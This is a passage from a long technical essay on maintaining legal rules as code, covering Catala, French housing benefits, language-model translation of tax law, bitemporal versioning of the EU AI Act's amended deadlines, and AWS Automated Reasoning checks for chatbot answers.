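Two exceptions apply to the couple who rented out their home, and neither outranks the other, so the Catala program stops with an error that points to both rules. Each rule is written beneath the paragraph of law it encodes, so a lawyer can read the two paragraphs and decide which limit should prevail. The programmer then makes `rented` an exception to `joint` if the rental limit should prevail, which gives the couple $100,000, or does the reverse if the couple's limit should. As COHUBICOL explains, the order of precedence is then part of the source code, where anyone can inspect it.

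In a conventional program, the maintainer would have put the rental rule in an if/else chain, and its position there would have decided the couple's case without anyone noticing the conflict. The shop's clearance rule raised the same problem. Running a Catala program does reveal such a conflict, but only when a case triggers it. If every test household is single or has never rented out its home, the conflict will stay hidden until the program processes a couple who have rented out theirs.

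### A lawyer and a programmer at one screen

Keeping a general rule separate from its exceptions lets the code follow the order of the law, as the method for writing Catala requires. Merigoux and Huttner think lawyers can understand a program's logic and get used to its notation, but cannot follow the way programmers organise it, because one article may affect ten places in the code and one piece of code may implement ten articles. Administrations usually give programmers a specification, written in ordinary French but arranged like a program. The lawyers who write it often know little about programming, so it tends to be too vague to code from.

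Their alternative is for a lawyer and a programmer to work on one file together. The lawyer collects every relevant law and regulation in the file, and the pair goes through the text paragraph by paragraph, asking whether there is anything to compute. If there is, the programmer writes the code directly below the paragraph, and the lawyer reads it and asks what it does in awkward cases. If not, the programmer leaves a comment. The finished file has the close match between text and rules that Bench-Capon and Coenen called isomorphism, and keeping the two side by side preserves that match.

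Each session produces many small decisions about what the law means. For instance, the Catala code for section 121 counts "2 years" as 730 days, a choice the section leaves open. Merigoux and Huttner want administrations to publish the code so that people can see such choices and contest them. Having the legal text beside the code also helps catch mistakes. On a slide introducing the section, Merigoux's informal version of the rule requires "> 2 years" of ownership, but the section requires "2 years or more". The Catala version, written under the quoted text, correctly has `>= 730 day`.

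The Catala compiler can translate one file into several languages, including C for large batches and JavaScript for websites, so an authority with three income tax programs could maintain one. The designers proved mathematically that the main steps of this translation preserve the program's meaning. The proof cannot cover the step from law to Catala, because the law has no formal meaning to compare the program with. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022) leaves that step to the programmer, who must capture both the letter and the intent of the law.

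Some amendments will still require edits in several places. Before writing any rules, the pair declares all the facts that the law depends on, such as the periods when somebody lived in a home. An amendment that requires a new fact means changing both these shared declarations and the online forms that collect the facts. The British nationality program needed this kind of edit when a section on legitimacy made "parent" depend on a date.

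### What the housing benefit project found

French housing benefits were a realistic test of the method. About 5.5 million recipients share roughly €18 billion a year, under four formulas with many exceptions. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022, *Règles, calcul et politique*) wanted to compare the official program with the law but could not. The family benefits agency, CNAF, had published its older COBOL code, but the researchers found it unreadable. CNAF had not published a newer part, which ran on Oracle Intelligent Advisor (formerly Oracle Policy Automation). So the researchers wrote their own version in Catala.

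| Part of the work | Amount |
|---|---|
| Laws and regulations collected | 106 pages |
| Catala code written | 7,000 lines |
| Combined document of law and code | 285 pages |
| Lawyer and programmer working as a pair | 50 hours |
| Legal research and other programming | 120 hours |
| Total labour | 1.5 to 2 person-months |

This is a modest amount of work for a benefit of that size. At the same rate, translating all 3,500 pages of the Tax Code would take one person about 50 to 66 months, or four to five and a half years, though much of the Code contains nothing to compute and the estimate leaves out testing. The pair translated two to three times as many pages per person-month as Fariba Sadri did on the nationality program in 1983, but even her translation took only two months, so a first translation has been practical for forty years. The project did not measure how much work it would take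 to keep the 7,000 lines current for a decade.

Writing the code exposed mistakes in the regulations. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another passage referred to a missing table of parameters. The researchers reported both, and an order of 29 July 2022 corrected them. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the English abstract of the study, treats such errors as a normal part of administrative writing. Maintainers therefore can't assume that the source text is correct, since a faithful translation of the first order would have set the amount almost €400 too high.

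The researchers also found that programmers' choices had shaped some of the questions put to claimants, so the answers suited the program better than the law. The online form asked pregnant women for the date of conception, which is medical information, probably because that date made the calculation easier. It also simplified the description of a claimant's family in a way that could confuse people.

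Interviews with ten officials showed that engineers in the housing ministry, not lawyers, wrote the regulations on calculation. If CNAF told them that its system could not implement a provision, they rewrote the provision. The ministries that supervised CNAF had no access to its code and lacked the expertise to inspect it, and CNAF itself had chosen the targets they set for improving it. When a regulation and its program differed, the program's version could therefore prevail, and nobody outside CNAF could see that a coded rule was out of date.

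The earlier Catala paper formalized French family benefits and, in doing so, uncovered a bug in the official implementation then in use. One bug is not enough to estimate how many bugs such programs contain, but the formalization was a fairly small project, and the official developers had missed the bug.

### Deployment and language models

By November 2022 the housing benefit file had become a generated document, *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022), which prints the law and the code together and gives the date each source file last changed. Catala has since reached version 1.1.0, but OCaml's *package catala* page still describes it as a research project. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) write in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* that the limits of the tax authority's current way of programming still make it hard to update its rules.

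Lorenzo and his co-authors tested whether language models could do some of this work. They split the published Catala files into 591 pairs, each matching a legal provision with its human-written code, and held back 89 for testing. Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced valid Catala for 2.2% of the provisions. With 16 examples, it did so for 88.8%. Two smaller models that the researchers trained on Catala reached 93.3%.

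Valid code can still be wrong. The study's other measures score how similar a model's code is to the human version, and none involves running the code to check whether a claimant gets the right amount. In one sample, a model missed an exception introduced by "except" and added a date that was not in the text. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and newer models would very likely make fewer such errors.

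Errors about dates are harder to fix with a better model. Catala programmers mark each rule with the period in which it applies. In the human-written code, one housing benefit rule with an amount of €8,181 applies from 1 January through 30 September 2023. A model gave the same rule an end date of 31 December, so a claim in November would have used an expired figure. The passage given to the model contained no end date, because a rule's end date usually comes from a later amendment. A maintainer or a model has to find that amendment to get the date right.

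Catala's treatment of exceptions can catch some mistakes in updating the rules. If a maintainer adds the new amount from 1 October as another exception of equal rank, two rules will apply to the November claim and the program will report a conflict. If nobody adds the new amount, the program will apply the old rule without warning.

Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that the models' code is often far from good enough to compute a country's taxes but may be useful as a draft for a lawyer and a programmer to correct. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a more ambitious design, has a language model translate statutes and precedents into an extended form of Catala. It treats every translation as the output of a random process and relies on a small trusted program, independent of the models, for its guarantees. Such a program can check a rule's logic but would miss a wrong end date that leaves the logic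 intact. Both projects concern first translations. A harder test, aimed at maintenance, would be to give a model last year's rules and this year's finance law and check which lines it changes.

### Why France can afford the upkeep

Upkeep on this scale is expensive. DGFiP's *Schéma directeur du numérique* (2025), its plan for its computer systems, lists more than 5,000 IT staff and 785 applications. Most of the digital work consists of maintaining existing systems, gradually modernising them and adapting them to new needs. The plan also prioritises fixing accumulated technical problems, after two decades in which new tools often came first. These figures cover everything from state accounts to property records, so the income tax rules account for only part of the cost.

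The tax authority has to pay to keep its encoded rules current because the state must calculate income tax every year, and a taxpayer whom it overcharges can appeal. The cost per person is also small, since one set of rules serves every household in the country. Dutch municipalities had to share a supplier to spread their costs in a similar way.

The yearly calendar helps DGFiP almost as much as the money does. British Coal's changes came from courts and many other sources all year round. DGFiP also has to follow court rulings, but most changes to the tax calculation arrive together in one law, and programmers know months ahead when they will need to start. Even when Parliament was late, nobody had to find out by chance that the rules had changed.

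Numerical answers are easier to check because an outdated threshold or rate usually changes the final amount, and a taxpayer who has made an estimate can spot the difference. A yes-or-no answer is more likely to stay the same when a rule changes. In the nationality program, for example, Peter was a citizen under either definition of "father".

These conditions are not enough on their own. Louvois, the French army's payroll system, had state funding and had to calculate amounts required by law, including 174 different bonuses and allowances. The contractors who built it had no real contact with the people who knew the military's rules. Some families received no pay for months, while others later learned that they owed the state large sums, and the government scrapped the system. DGFiP, by contrast, has kept its programmers and tax lawyers in the same organisation, although they communicate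 mostly through test cases.

A company that runs an AI agent usually lacks several of these advantages. A shop has no legal duty to keep its refund rules in code, and it can switch the guardrail off or stop updating it if the upkeep becomes a nuisance. Its budget for upkeep depends on its own sales, unless a supplier maintains rules for many customers. Consumer law, payment systems and product ranges change at different times of the year. The guardrail outputs "allow" or "block", so an outdated rule can give many right answers before it gives a wrong one.

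The shop has some advantages over the tax authority. Its policy may be five pages long instead of 3,500, and it can group policy changes into a few scheduled releases. It can also rewrite a clause that is too awkward to encode, as the French housing ministry did when CNAF objected, and the shop can do so openly.

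## The EU AI Act's postponed deadlines and the versioning of rules

The French tax authority knows roughly when each year's amendments will arrive, but companies that sell AI systems in Europe had less certainty in 2026. The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. For many of these systems, the duties were to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed them by sixteen months.

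### Six days before the deadline

The Act sorts high-risk systems into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component in products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, set a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and a later one for the product group. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed both high-risk dates. It also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

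| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps | No such rule | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The transparency duties did start on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A maintainer who replaced every "2 August 2026" in a rule set with "2 December 2027" would therefore have postponed them by mistake. The Omnibus's only change to these duties was to give providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

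The industry had ample warning of a change, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. As IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes the proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready. A rule set would have had to store that start as a condition instead of a date, because it depended on a future decision. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of its negotiating position, has fixed dates instead. The final law adopted Parliament's dates for high-risk systems but not its 2 November deadline for marking content. When negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) warned clients that the deal would have no legal effect until it was formally adopted and published.

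An engineer writing a compliance check in early 2026 therefore had to use 2 August 2026, while expecting the date to change. The rule the Commission proposed never became law. Parliament's position contained the final dates for high-risk systems, though they did not yet have legal force, and its deadline for marking content differed from the one adopted. The sensible course was to keep the proposed dates in a separate list of pending changes and check them against the final text, which the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July and the Official Journal published on 24 July.

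### One question with two right answers

Suppose a company plans to launch a program for ranking job applicants on 3 August 2026. The company's compliance check blocks any system that is subject to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and lacks the required paperwork. If the program lacks that paperwork, whether the check should block it depends on whether the duties apply on 3 August.

They do under the law as it stood on 20 July, because they start on 2 August, but not under the law as it stood on 28 July, because there they start on 2 December 2027. The launch date is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the launch date cannot give both answers. It also needs a date that identifies which version of the law the question is about.

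The launch date belongs to valid time, and the date for the state of the law belongs to record time. A table of rule versions needs both kinds of date. In the table below, each version stops being the recorded law at the start of the day in the last column.

| Version | Rule | Valid from | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annex III duties | 2 August 2026 | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
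| 2 | Annex III duties | 2 December 2027 | 27 July 2026 | (open) |
| 3 | Annex I duties | 2 August 2027 | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| 4 | Annex I duties | 2 August 2028 | 27 July 2026 | (open) |
| 5 | Nudification ban | 2 December 2026 | 27 July 2026 | (open) |

With T for the date of the event and R for the date on the record axis, the query is:

```
binds(Rule, T, R)  if  version(Rule, Valid_from, Rec_from, Rec_until)
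                       and Valid_from <= T
                       and Rec_from <= R and R < Rec_until
```

For R = 20 July 2026, only version 1 of the Annex III duties is on record. Its starting date is before 3 August, so the answer is yes. For R = 28 July, version 1 has been replaced by version 2, whose starting date is after 3 August 2026, so the answer is no. A fuller table would also have a "valid until" column for rules that expire.

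Alice's citizenship needed only the valid-time axis, but the job-applicant program needs both axes because legislators changed the rule for a future date before that date arrived.

The table also makes semantic comparison easy. Versions 1 and 2 disagree on every day from 2 August 2026 to 1 December 2027 (487 days) and on no others, and a manager can check that range in a few seconds. Maintainers can also enter a rule before it applies. In version 5, they could enter the nudification ban in July, and the program would apply it from December. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December.

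The date of that ban is easier to encode than its conditions. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The examples of safeguards in the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of the regulation, include "runtime prompt guardrails". Somebody has to judge whether a particular guardrail is adequate, because no column in the table can determine that.

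The table starts record time for the Omnibus on 27 July, when it entered into force, because the question was what the law required. The Omnibus had been signed by 20 July and published by 24 July, but was not yet in force. A company may update its own program later than that. If its maintainers install version 2 on 10 August, the check will wrongly block the launch on 3 August. To explain that error later, the company has to know both when the law changed and when its own rule set changed. It can store the installation date in another column or log the version number with every decision.

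### What a single current file loses

Two hypothetical companies have the same kind of product and are missing the same paperwork. On 20 July, each company's check blocks the launch. The first company cancels its advertising, but a manager at the second overrides the check and keeps the launch date of 3 August.

Both checks were right about the law as it stood on 20 July, and the second company's manager was lucky. An auditor who examines both companies in 2027 with only the current rules will wrongly conclude that the first company's check malfunctioned and that the manager corrected an error. The auditor needs the old rules to judge the decisions made on 20 July and the new rules to judge whether the launch was lawful.

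Version control software stores every past state of a program's files, so the auditor can restore the rule set of 20 July and run it again. Some commercial guardrails also save numbered versions. But this recovers only record time, and only for the company's own record. If the rule in the file is just "high-risk systems need paperwork", with no starting date, someone must have switched it on by hand on the right day. The auditor cannot tell from the restored file what the rule would have required of a launch two weeks later.

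Official publishers keep a similar history for the text of the law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, combines an act with its amendments into consolidated versions and lists every version. Each has an identifier that ends in a date. For the AI Act, an early one is 02024R1689-20240712, and a later one ends in 20260727. The date in the identifier corresponds only roughly to record time, because 12 July 2024 is the day the Official Journal published the Act, whereas 27 July 2026 is the day the Omnibus entered into force. Article 113 of the Act gives the valid times.

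These versions are also only a documentation tool without legal effect, according to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, so a company in a dispute has to rely on the Official Journal. According to EUR-Lex's *Methodology on Consolidation*, the editors don't consolidate some acts, typically short-lived ones on the daily management of agriculture. A maintainer who watched only for new consolidated versions would miss amendments to those acts.

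Copies elsewhere are riskier still. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* exists in two versions with the same title at different web addresses. One gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III rules, while the other gives 2 December 2027, with an explanation that the Omnibus changed the date. Neither version is dated. A language model looking up the deadline could find the wrong version and cite an official source for an outdated answer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* avoids this problem by giving the full identifier of the consolidated version it copied.

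A version date may not be enough when a law has separate versions in two jurisdictions. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005), on microbes in food, has an EU version on EUR-Lex and a British one on legislation.gov.uk. The British version has followed Britain's own amendments since the end of 2020. A food company that trades in both markets has to record the jurisdiction as well as the two dates.

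### Dates in other articles

The timetable appears in Article 111(2) as well as Article 113. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The old wording, still available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, set the cut-off for this exemption at 2 August 2026.

The Omnibus replaced that fixed date with a reference to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Programmers do the same when they replace a duplicated number with a reference to a single value. A maintainer who updated only the starting date and left the old cut-off in the rule set would get later cases wrong. If the program for ranking applicants came out in October 2026, the new wording exempts it even after December 2027, as long as its design stays the same, but the outdated rule set would impose the full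 duties on it in December 2027.

The new reference is ambiguous because Article 113 contains several dates for Chapter III. Section 4 of the chapter, on the bodies that inspect AI systems, has applied since August 2025, and Sections 1 to 3 have one date for Annex III systems and another for Annex I systems. The natural reading is that each system gets the date for its own group. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) supports this in a recital about systems sold before "the relevant provisions" apply. It also explains that the deciding date is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so changing one constant in the program is not enough. The program also needs a new data field for the first unit's date.

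The duty to promote AI literacy is easier to encode incorrectly. Article 4 originally obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding. Article 4 is in Chapter I, which still applies from 2 February 2025 under the amended Article 113. A program that took the consolidated text literally would therefore apply wording that legislators adopted in July 2026 to a company's conduct in March 2025. Lawyers normally read an amendment as governing only what happens after it takes effect, unless it clearly provides otherwise. On that reading, the old duty applies from 2 February 2025 to 26 July 2026, and the new one from 27 July. The article doesn't give the old duty's end date, so a maintainer has to infer it.

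### Repeal and annulment

A legislature that repeals a rule usually leaves the rule's past effects in place, whereas a court that annuls a rule usually treats it as invalid from the start. *Changing Legal Systems* (2010), by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, examines this difference and calls repeal "abrogation".

Take a shop that charges customers a €5 fee for returning goods, starting in January. If the shop abolishes the fee from 1 June, that is a repeal. If a court rules in June that the shop never had the right to charge it, that is an annulment. The answers differ for a customer who returned a coat in March:

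| Return made in | As of April | As of July, after repeal | As of July, after annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Fee due | Fee due | No fee |
| August | Fee due | No fee | No fee |

After the repeal, the maintainer records a new version of the fee rule that is valid from January to the end of May. After the annulment, the maintainer records that the rule was never valid, and the customer can ask for the €5 back. In both cases the April version stays in the table, because it explains why the shop's agent charged the fee in March.

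Deleting the rule from the rule set would lose this distinction, because the same deletion would represent both events. Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model the two operations with standard methods for removing statements from a set of beliefs, but concluded that these methods were inadequate. They then proposed a logic with two timelines. The first runs inside a given version of the legal system and corresponds to valid time. The second tracks how the system changes from version to version and corresponds to record time.

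Two dates still don't settle every consequence of an annulment. The shop may have used the fee income to calculate a bonus for its staff, and somebody has to decide whether to reopen that calculation. Courts sometimes limit the retroactive effect of a ruling, for example to protect cases that have already closed. The maintainer then has to record the limit as another rule.

The Omnibus narrowly avoided this difficulty because it entered into force before 2 August, so the Annex III duties never bound anyone. If it had entered into force on 10 August without retrospective effect, the duties would have applied for eight days and then lapsed until December 2027. A company that launched a non-compliant system on 3 August would have been in breach for a week, and its auditors would have had to determine whether the Omnibus had cancelled the breach or only suspended the duty. The Parliament and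 Council gave the approaching deadline as their reason for bringing the Omnibus into force only three days after publication.

### Two rules and one unwanted result

Sometimes an authority orders that a result be removed without naming the rule that produces it. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson showed in *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981) that such an order can be ambiguous. When several rules together support a result, removing any one of them may be enough, and each choice leaves a different set of rules behind.

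The Omnibus contains a real example. In simplified form, the original Act included these two rules, where S is an AI system and P is a kind of product:

```
R1   in_section_A(machinery)
R2   must_meet_requirements(S)  if  safety_component(S, P)
                                    and in_section_A(P)
```

Section A is the part of Annex I whose products fall fully under the Act. Together the rules imply that an AI system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near must meet the Act's requirements. Legislators decided that machinery law should regulate such systems instead. Each of the two rules is necessary for the result, so there are two smallest deletions that would remove it:

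| Deletion | Robot's safety system | Safety system in a lift |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No direct requirements | Requirements still apply |
| R2 | No direct requirements | No requirements |

Deleting either R1 or R2 carries out an instruction to exempt machinery from the requirements, but deleting R2 also exempts lifts, toys and medical devices. A third option is to keep both rules and add an exception for machinery to R2, which gives the same answers as deleting R1 as long as no other rule uses R1.

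If two rules independently produced the result, the maintainer would have to remove or change both, because either one left unchanged would still produce it.

Alchourrón and Makinson proposed ranking the norms and giving up the lower-ranking ones first. The ranking might reflect their source, with a statute above a ministerial order. But R1 and R2 come from the same regulation, so ranking by source doesn't determine which to give up. A partial ranking may leave several acceptable results, and somebody then has to choose one.

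The EU's legislators made the choice themselves by specifying that "in Section A, point 1 is deleted". They moved machinery law to Section B, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by that section. They also told the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A maintainer who followed only the AI Act would see that the duties for the robot had been removed, but would miss the corresponding requirements in machinery law.

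Most EU amendments specify changes to the text in this way, so EUR-Lex's editors can consolidate them by following the instructions. Shops and hospitals often change policy less precisely. A shop manager may write that the agent should stop asking for receipts on exchanges, without knowing that it asks because one rule treats exchanges as returns and another requires receipts for returns. Deleting the first rule may also remove the 30-day limit on exchanges, while deleting the second also ends the receipt requirement for refunds. The manager should see the results of each edit before anyone installs one.

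### Standards for recording versions and sources

Two public standards, Akoma Ntoso for legal documents and LegalRuleML for formal rules, provide formats for the information in the version table. OASIS, an industry body that sets data standards, approved Akoma Ntoso in 2018 and LegalRuleML in 2021.

Akoma Ntoso grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments. It marks up the articles and paragraphs of a law so that a program can refer to each one. It also separates the law as a continuing work from its successive versions, so that "the AI Act" and "the AI Act in English as of 27 July 2026" have different identifiers. A section of each file lists the events in the document's life. For the AI Act it might include, slightly simplified:

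```
<lifecycle>
  <eventRef date="2024-07-12" type="generation" source="#original"/>
  <eventRef date="2026-07-27" type="amendment"  source="#omnibus"/>
</lifecycle>
```

The second entry points to the act that made the change. Other elements can record which provisions the amendment altered and when each was in force or had effect. A program can then find every article that the Omnibus changed without comparing the texts word by word.

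LegalRuleML connects formal rules to such documents. One rule may come from several provisions, and one provision may support several rules, so it allows looser links than strict isomorphism. The format also distinguishes the time when a rule is in force from the time when it takes effect. In plain notation instead of the standard's own, the entry for version 2 might be:

```
rule:        Annex III duties bind
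source:      AI Act, Article 113, third paragraph, point (c)(i)
in force:    from 27 July 2026
effective:   from 2 December 2027
author:      compliance team
```

Here the record time starts on the date of entry into force, and the valid time starts on the effective date. The source link works like the links in British Coal's maintenance tools, so when Article 113 changes again, a program can list every rule that depends on it.

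Public bodies use Akoma Ntoso in their everyday work. Legislation.gov.uk offers British statutes in it, and the European Parliament and the Commission have built drafting software around it. LegalRuleML is used much less, and mostly in research. The best-known example is the DAPRECO knowledge base, in which Livio Robaldo and colleagues (2020) encoded provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, in several hundred formulas. It shows that the format can represent a long and difficult law, but not that the formulas can be kept correct as the law changes. LegalRuleML is probably used less because it takes more work, since writing a formal rule requires deciding what the law means and marking up a statute does not.

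Neither format detects amendments automatically. Somebody has to enter the Omnibus as an event in the Akoma Ntoso file, and until then the file shows the old text with no sign that it is out of date. The twelve changes still to be applied to the British Nationality Act page show that even a well-run public service can have a backlog. The company also has to connect its own rules to the published file and act on the warnings.

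LegalRuleML can store competing interpretations of one provision as alternatives, each with its own author. For the cut-off in Article 111(2), a compliance team could record one rule that gives each system the date for its own group and another that applies 2 December 2027 to every system. A lift's safety system first sold in March 2028 is exempt under the first rule but not under the second. The company still has to choose one rule before its program can give an answer.

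## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A company can store its formal rules in a format such as LegalRuleML, but somebody still has to write them. In August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Automated Reasoning checks, a product that uses a language model to write the first version of the rules. It is part of Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies run language models. A company uploads a document such as its staff handbook, and the product tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with it.

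The product checks statements, not tool calls. It works "in detect mode only", according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, which means that it returns a verdict and the customer's program decides whether to send, rewrite or withhold the answer.

### How a handbook becomes rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the product works. The software first splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express and writes the variables and rules they need. If the model makes a syntax error, it gets the error message and tries again. The software then combines the passages, merging variables that appear to mean the same thing. It produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document.

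The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard notation that puts the operator first, so that "if x, then y" becomes `(=> x y)`. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule for parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Each variable also has an English description, which helps language models match the variable to what people write. For example, the recommended description of `tenureMonths` explains that two years means 24 months.

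Some of the handbook's content can end up in these descriptions instead of the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* suggests describing `isFullTime` as true for anyone who works 40 or more hours a week. If the company redefined full-time work as 35 hours, the rule for parental leave would need no edit, but the description would be out of date, and no logical check of the rules could detect that.

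### How the solver tests an answer

Suppose a full-time employee mentions that she has worked for the company for 18 months and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models, three in the published experiments, separately translate this exchange into the variables of the rule set:

```
premises:  isFullTime = true,  tenureMonths = 18
claim:     eligibleForParentalLeave = true
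```

If too few of the translations agree, the product reports an ambiguity and stops. Otherwise it passes the translation to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a case where the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If there is none, the claim follows from them.

The table shows the main verdicts, assuming the rule set also has a rule denying leave to full-time employees with 12 months or less.

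| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules | 18 months, "Yes, you are eligible" |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts the rules | 8 months, "Yes, you are eligible" |
| Satisfiable | The answer depends on facts nobody gave | No length of service, "Yes, you are eligible" |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
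| Translation ambiguous | The models read the text differently | "Can they take leave?" |

The solver is most useful where rules interact. An and colleagues invented a park that charges $50, with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and credits sold below face value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved this answer. They calculated a price of $35.75 and dismissed the credits because using them reduces the senior discount. But a visitor who pays $9 for $15 worth of credits can get in for $35.34. The solver found a combination that made entry possible, so it did not accept the chatbot's answer. Newer models may well calculate this correctly, but a solver doesn't rely on anyone thinking to use the credits.

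### Cutting the requirement from 12 months to 6

AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example of an update in which a company changes its handbook to require 6 months of service for parental leave instead of 12.

The rule quoted above grants leave but never refuses it. Unlike Prolog, an SMT solver does not treat whatever it cannot prove as false, so with that rule alone, both "yes" and "no" would be Satisfiable for an employee of 8 months. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* supplies the missing refusal. The old rules are then:

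```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))   eligibleForParentalLeave)
(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 12))  (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

The new rules are:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 6))    eligibleForParentalLeave)
(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 6))   (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

The number occurs twice, so a maintainer can easily change one rule and miss the other. For a full-time employee of 8 months, the verdicts are:

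| Rule set | "Yes, you are eligible" | "No, you are not eligible" |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | Invalid | Valid |
| Only the granting rule changed | Impossible | Impossible |
| Only the refusing rule changed | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |
| Both rules changed | Valid | Invalid |

In the second row, the rules contradict each other for anyone with 7 to 12 months of service. This is the soft inconsistency that British Coal's unfinished contradiction tool was meant to find. The product's quality report flags conflicting rules after every build. The third row has a gap in the rules rather than a contradiction.

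If nobody updates the rules, the check can make the chatbot's answers worse. Suppose the chatbot looks up the current handbook and correctly tells the employee with 8 months of service that she is eligible. The check returns Invalid and cites the 12-month rule. AWS recommends passing the violated rules back to the language model so that it can correct its answer, which here would replace a correct answer with an outdated one. If the chatbot also uses the old handbook and says she is ineligible, the check returns Valid and supplies a proof.

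AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes how maintainers can store an exchange together with the verdict they expect. Say the company has stored "yes" answers to full-time employees of 3, 8 and 18 months, with the expected verdicts Invalid, Invalid and Valid. All three tests still pass on the day the handbook changes, as the shop's refund tests did. After a correct edit, the test for 8 months fails, as it should, and the maintainer has to change its expected verdict to Valid. The other two tests pass before and after the edit, as would any test outside the range of 7 to 12 months.

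One example repair on AWS's troubleshooting page contains a small mistranslation. The source document requires "12+ months" of service, which normally includes exactly 12, but the repaired rule has `> 12`. A test at exactly 12 months would have exposed the mistake.

### Versions, source links and generated tests

Maintainers edit a draft of the rule set and save numbered versions that nobody can alter. A company can attach one of these versions to its guardrail and keep working on the draft without affecting live answers. Earlier versions remain available for "rollback or comparison purposes", according to an AWS technical reference. Each rule cited in a verdict carries the identifier of its version, so a company that logs its verdicts can later show an auditor which rules were in use.

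Like other version histories, this one covers record time but not valid time. If the 6-month requirement applies only to leave that starts in 2027 or later, the rule set needs both requirements and a variable for the start of the leave. The rule language has true-or-false values, numbers and fixed lists of options, but no dates, so the maintainer has to express the date as one of these. An and colleagues list a document's implicit time limits as one cause of wrong formalizations.

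Since February 2026, reviewers have also been able to trace rules and variables to passages in the uploaded document, a feature introduced in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). A fidelity report lists the document's statements, shows which rules depend on each, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. British Coal's engineers had to create such links by hand. With this report, the person who wrote the handbook can find the rules on parental leave without knowing SMT-LIB. But the report compares the rules with the document the maintainer supplies, so an outdated rule set can score well against an outdated handbook.

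The product can generate two kinds of test. For the first, it derives a situation from the rules and asks a reviewer whether it is realistic. If the rule set contains only the granting rule, for example, it might propose an eligible full-time employee with 3 months of service, and a reviewer who rejects this has found that the refusal rule is missing. For the second, available since November 2025, it writes questions and answers from the uploaded document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). Both save work when a company first builds its rule set, but neither reveals that the handbook has changed, because the tests come from the existing rules or the document uploaded earlier.

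### Letting the product propose the edit

In June 2026, AWS added a feature that drafts policy edits. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), describes two versions. One rewrites the descriptions of variables that the translating models confuse, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`. The other, called iterative refinement, changes the rules.

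For the parental leave update, the maintainer supplies the current rules, the revised handbook and, optionally, an instruction such as "update the tenure requirement from 12 to 6 months". The software drafts an edit, runs the stored tests against it and revises it if the tests that were failing still fail. After a few minutes, a review screen shows which rules and variables would change, along with each stored test's result before and after the edit. If the reviewer accepts the edit, the draft rules change, but live answers stay the same until someone saves a new version and attaches it to the guardrail.

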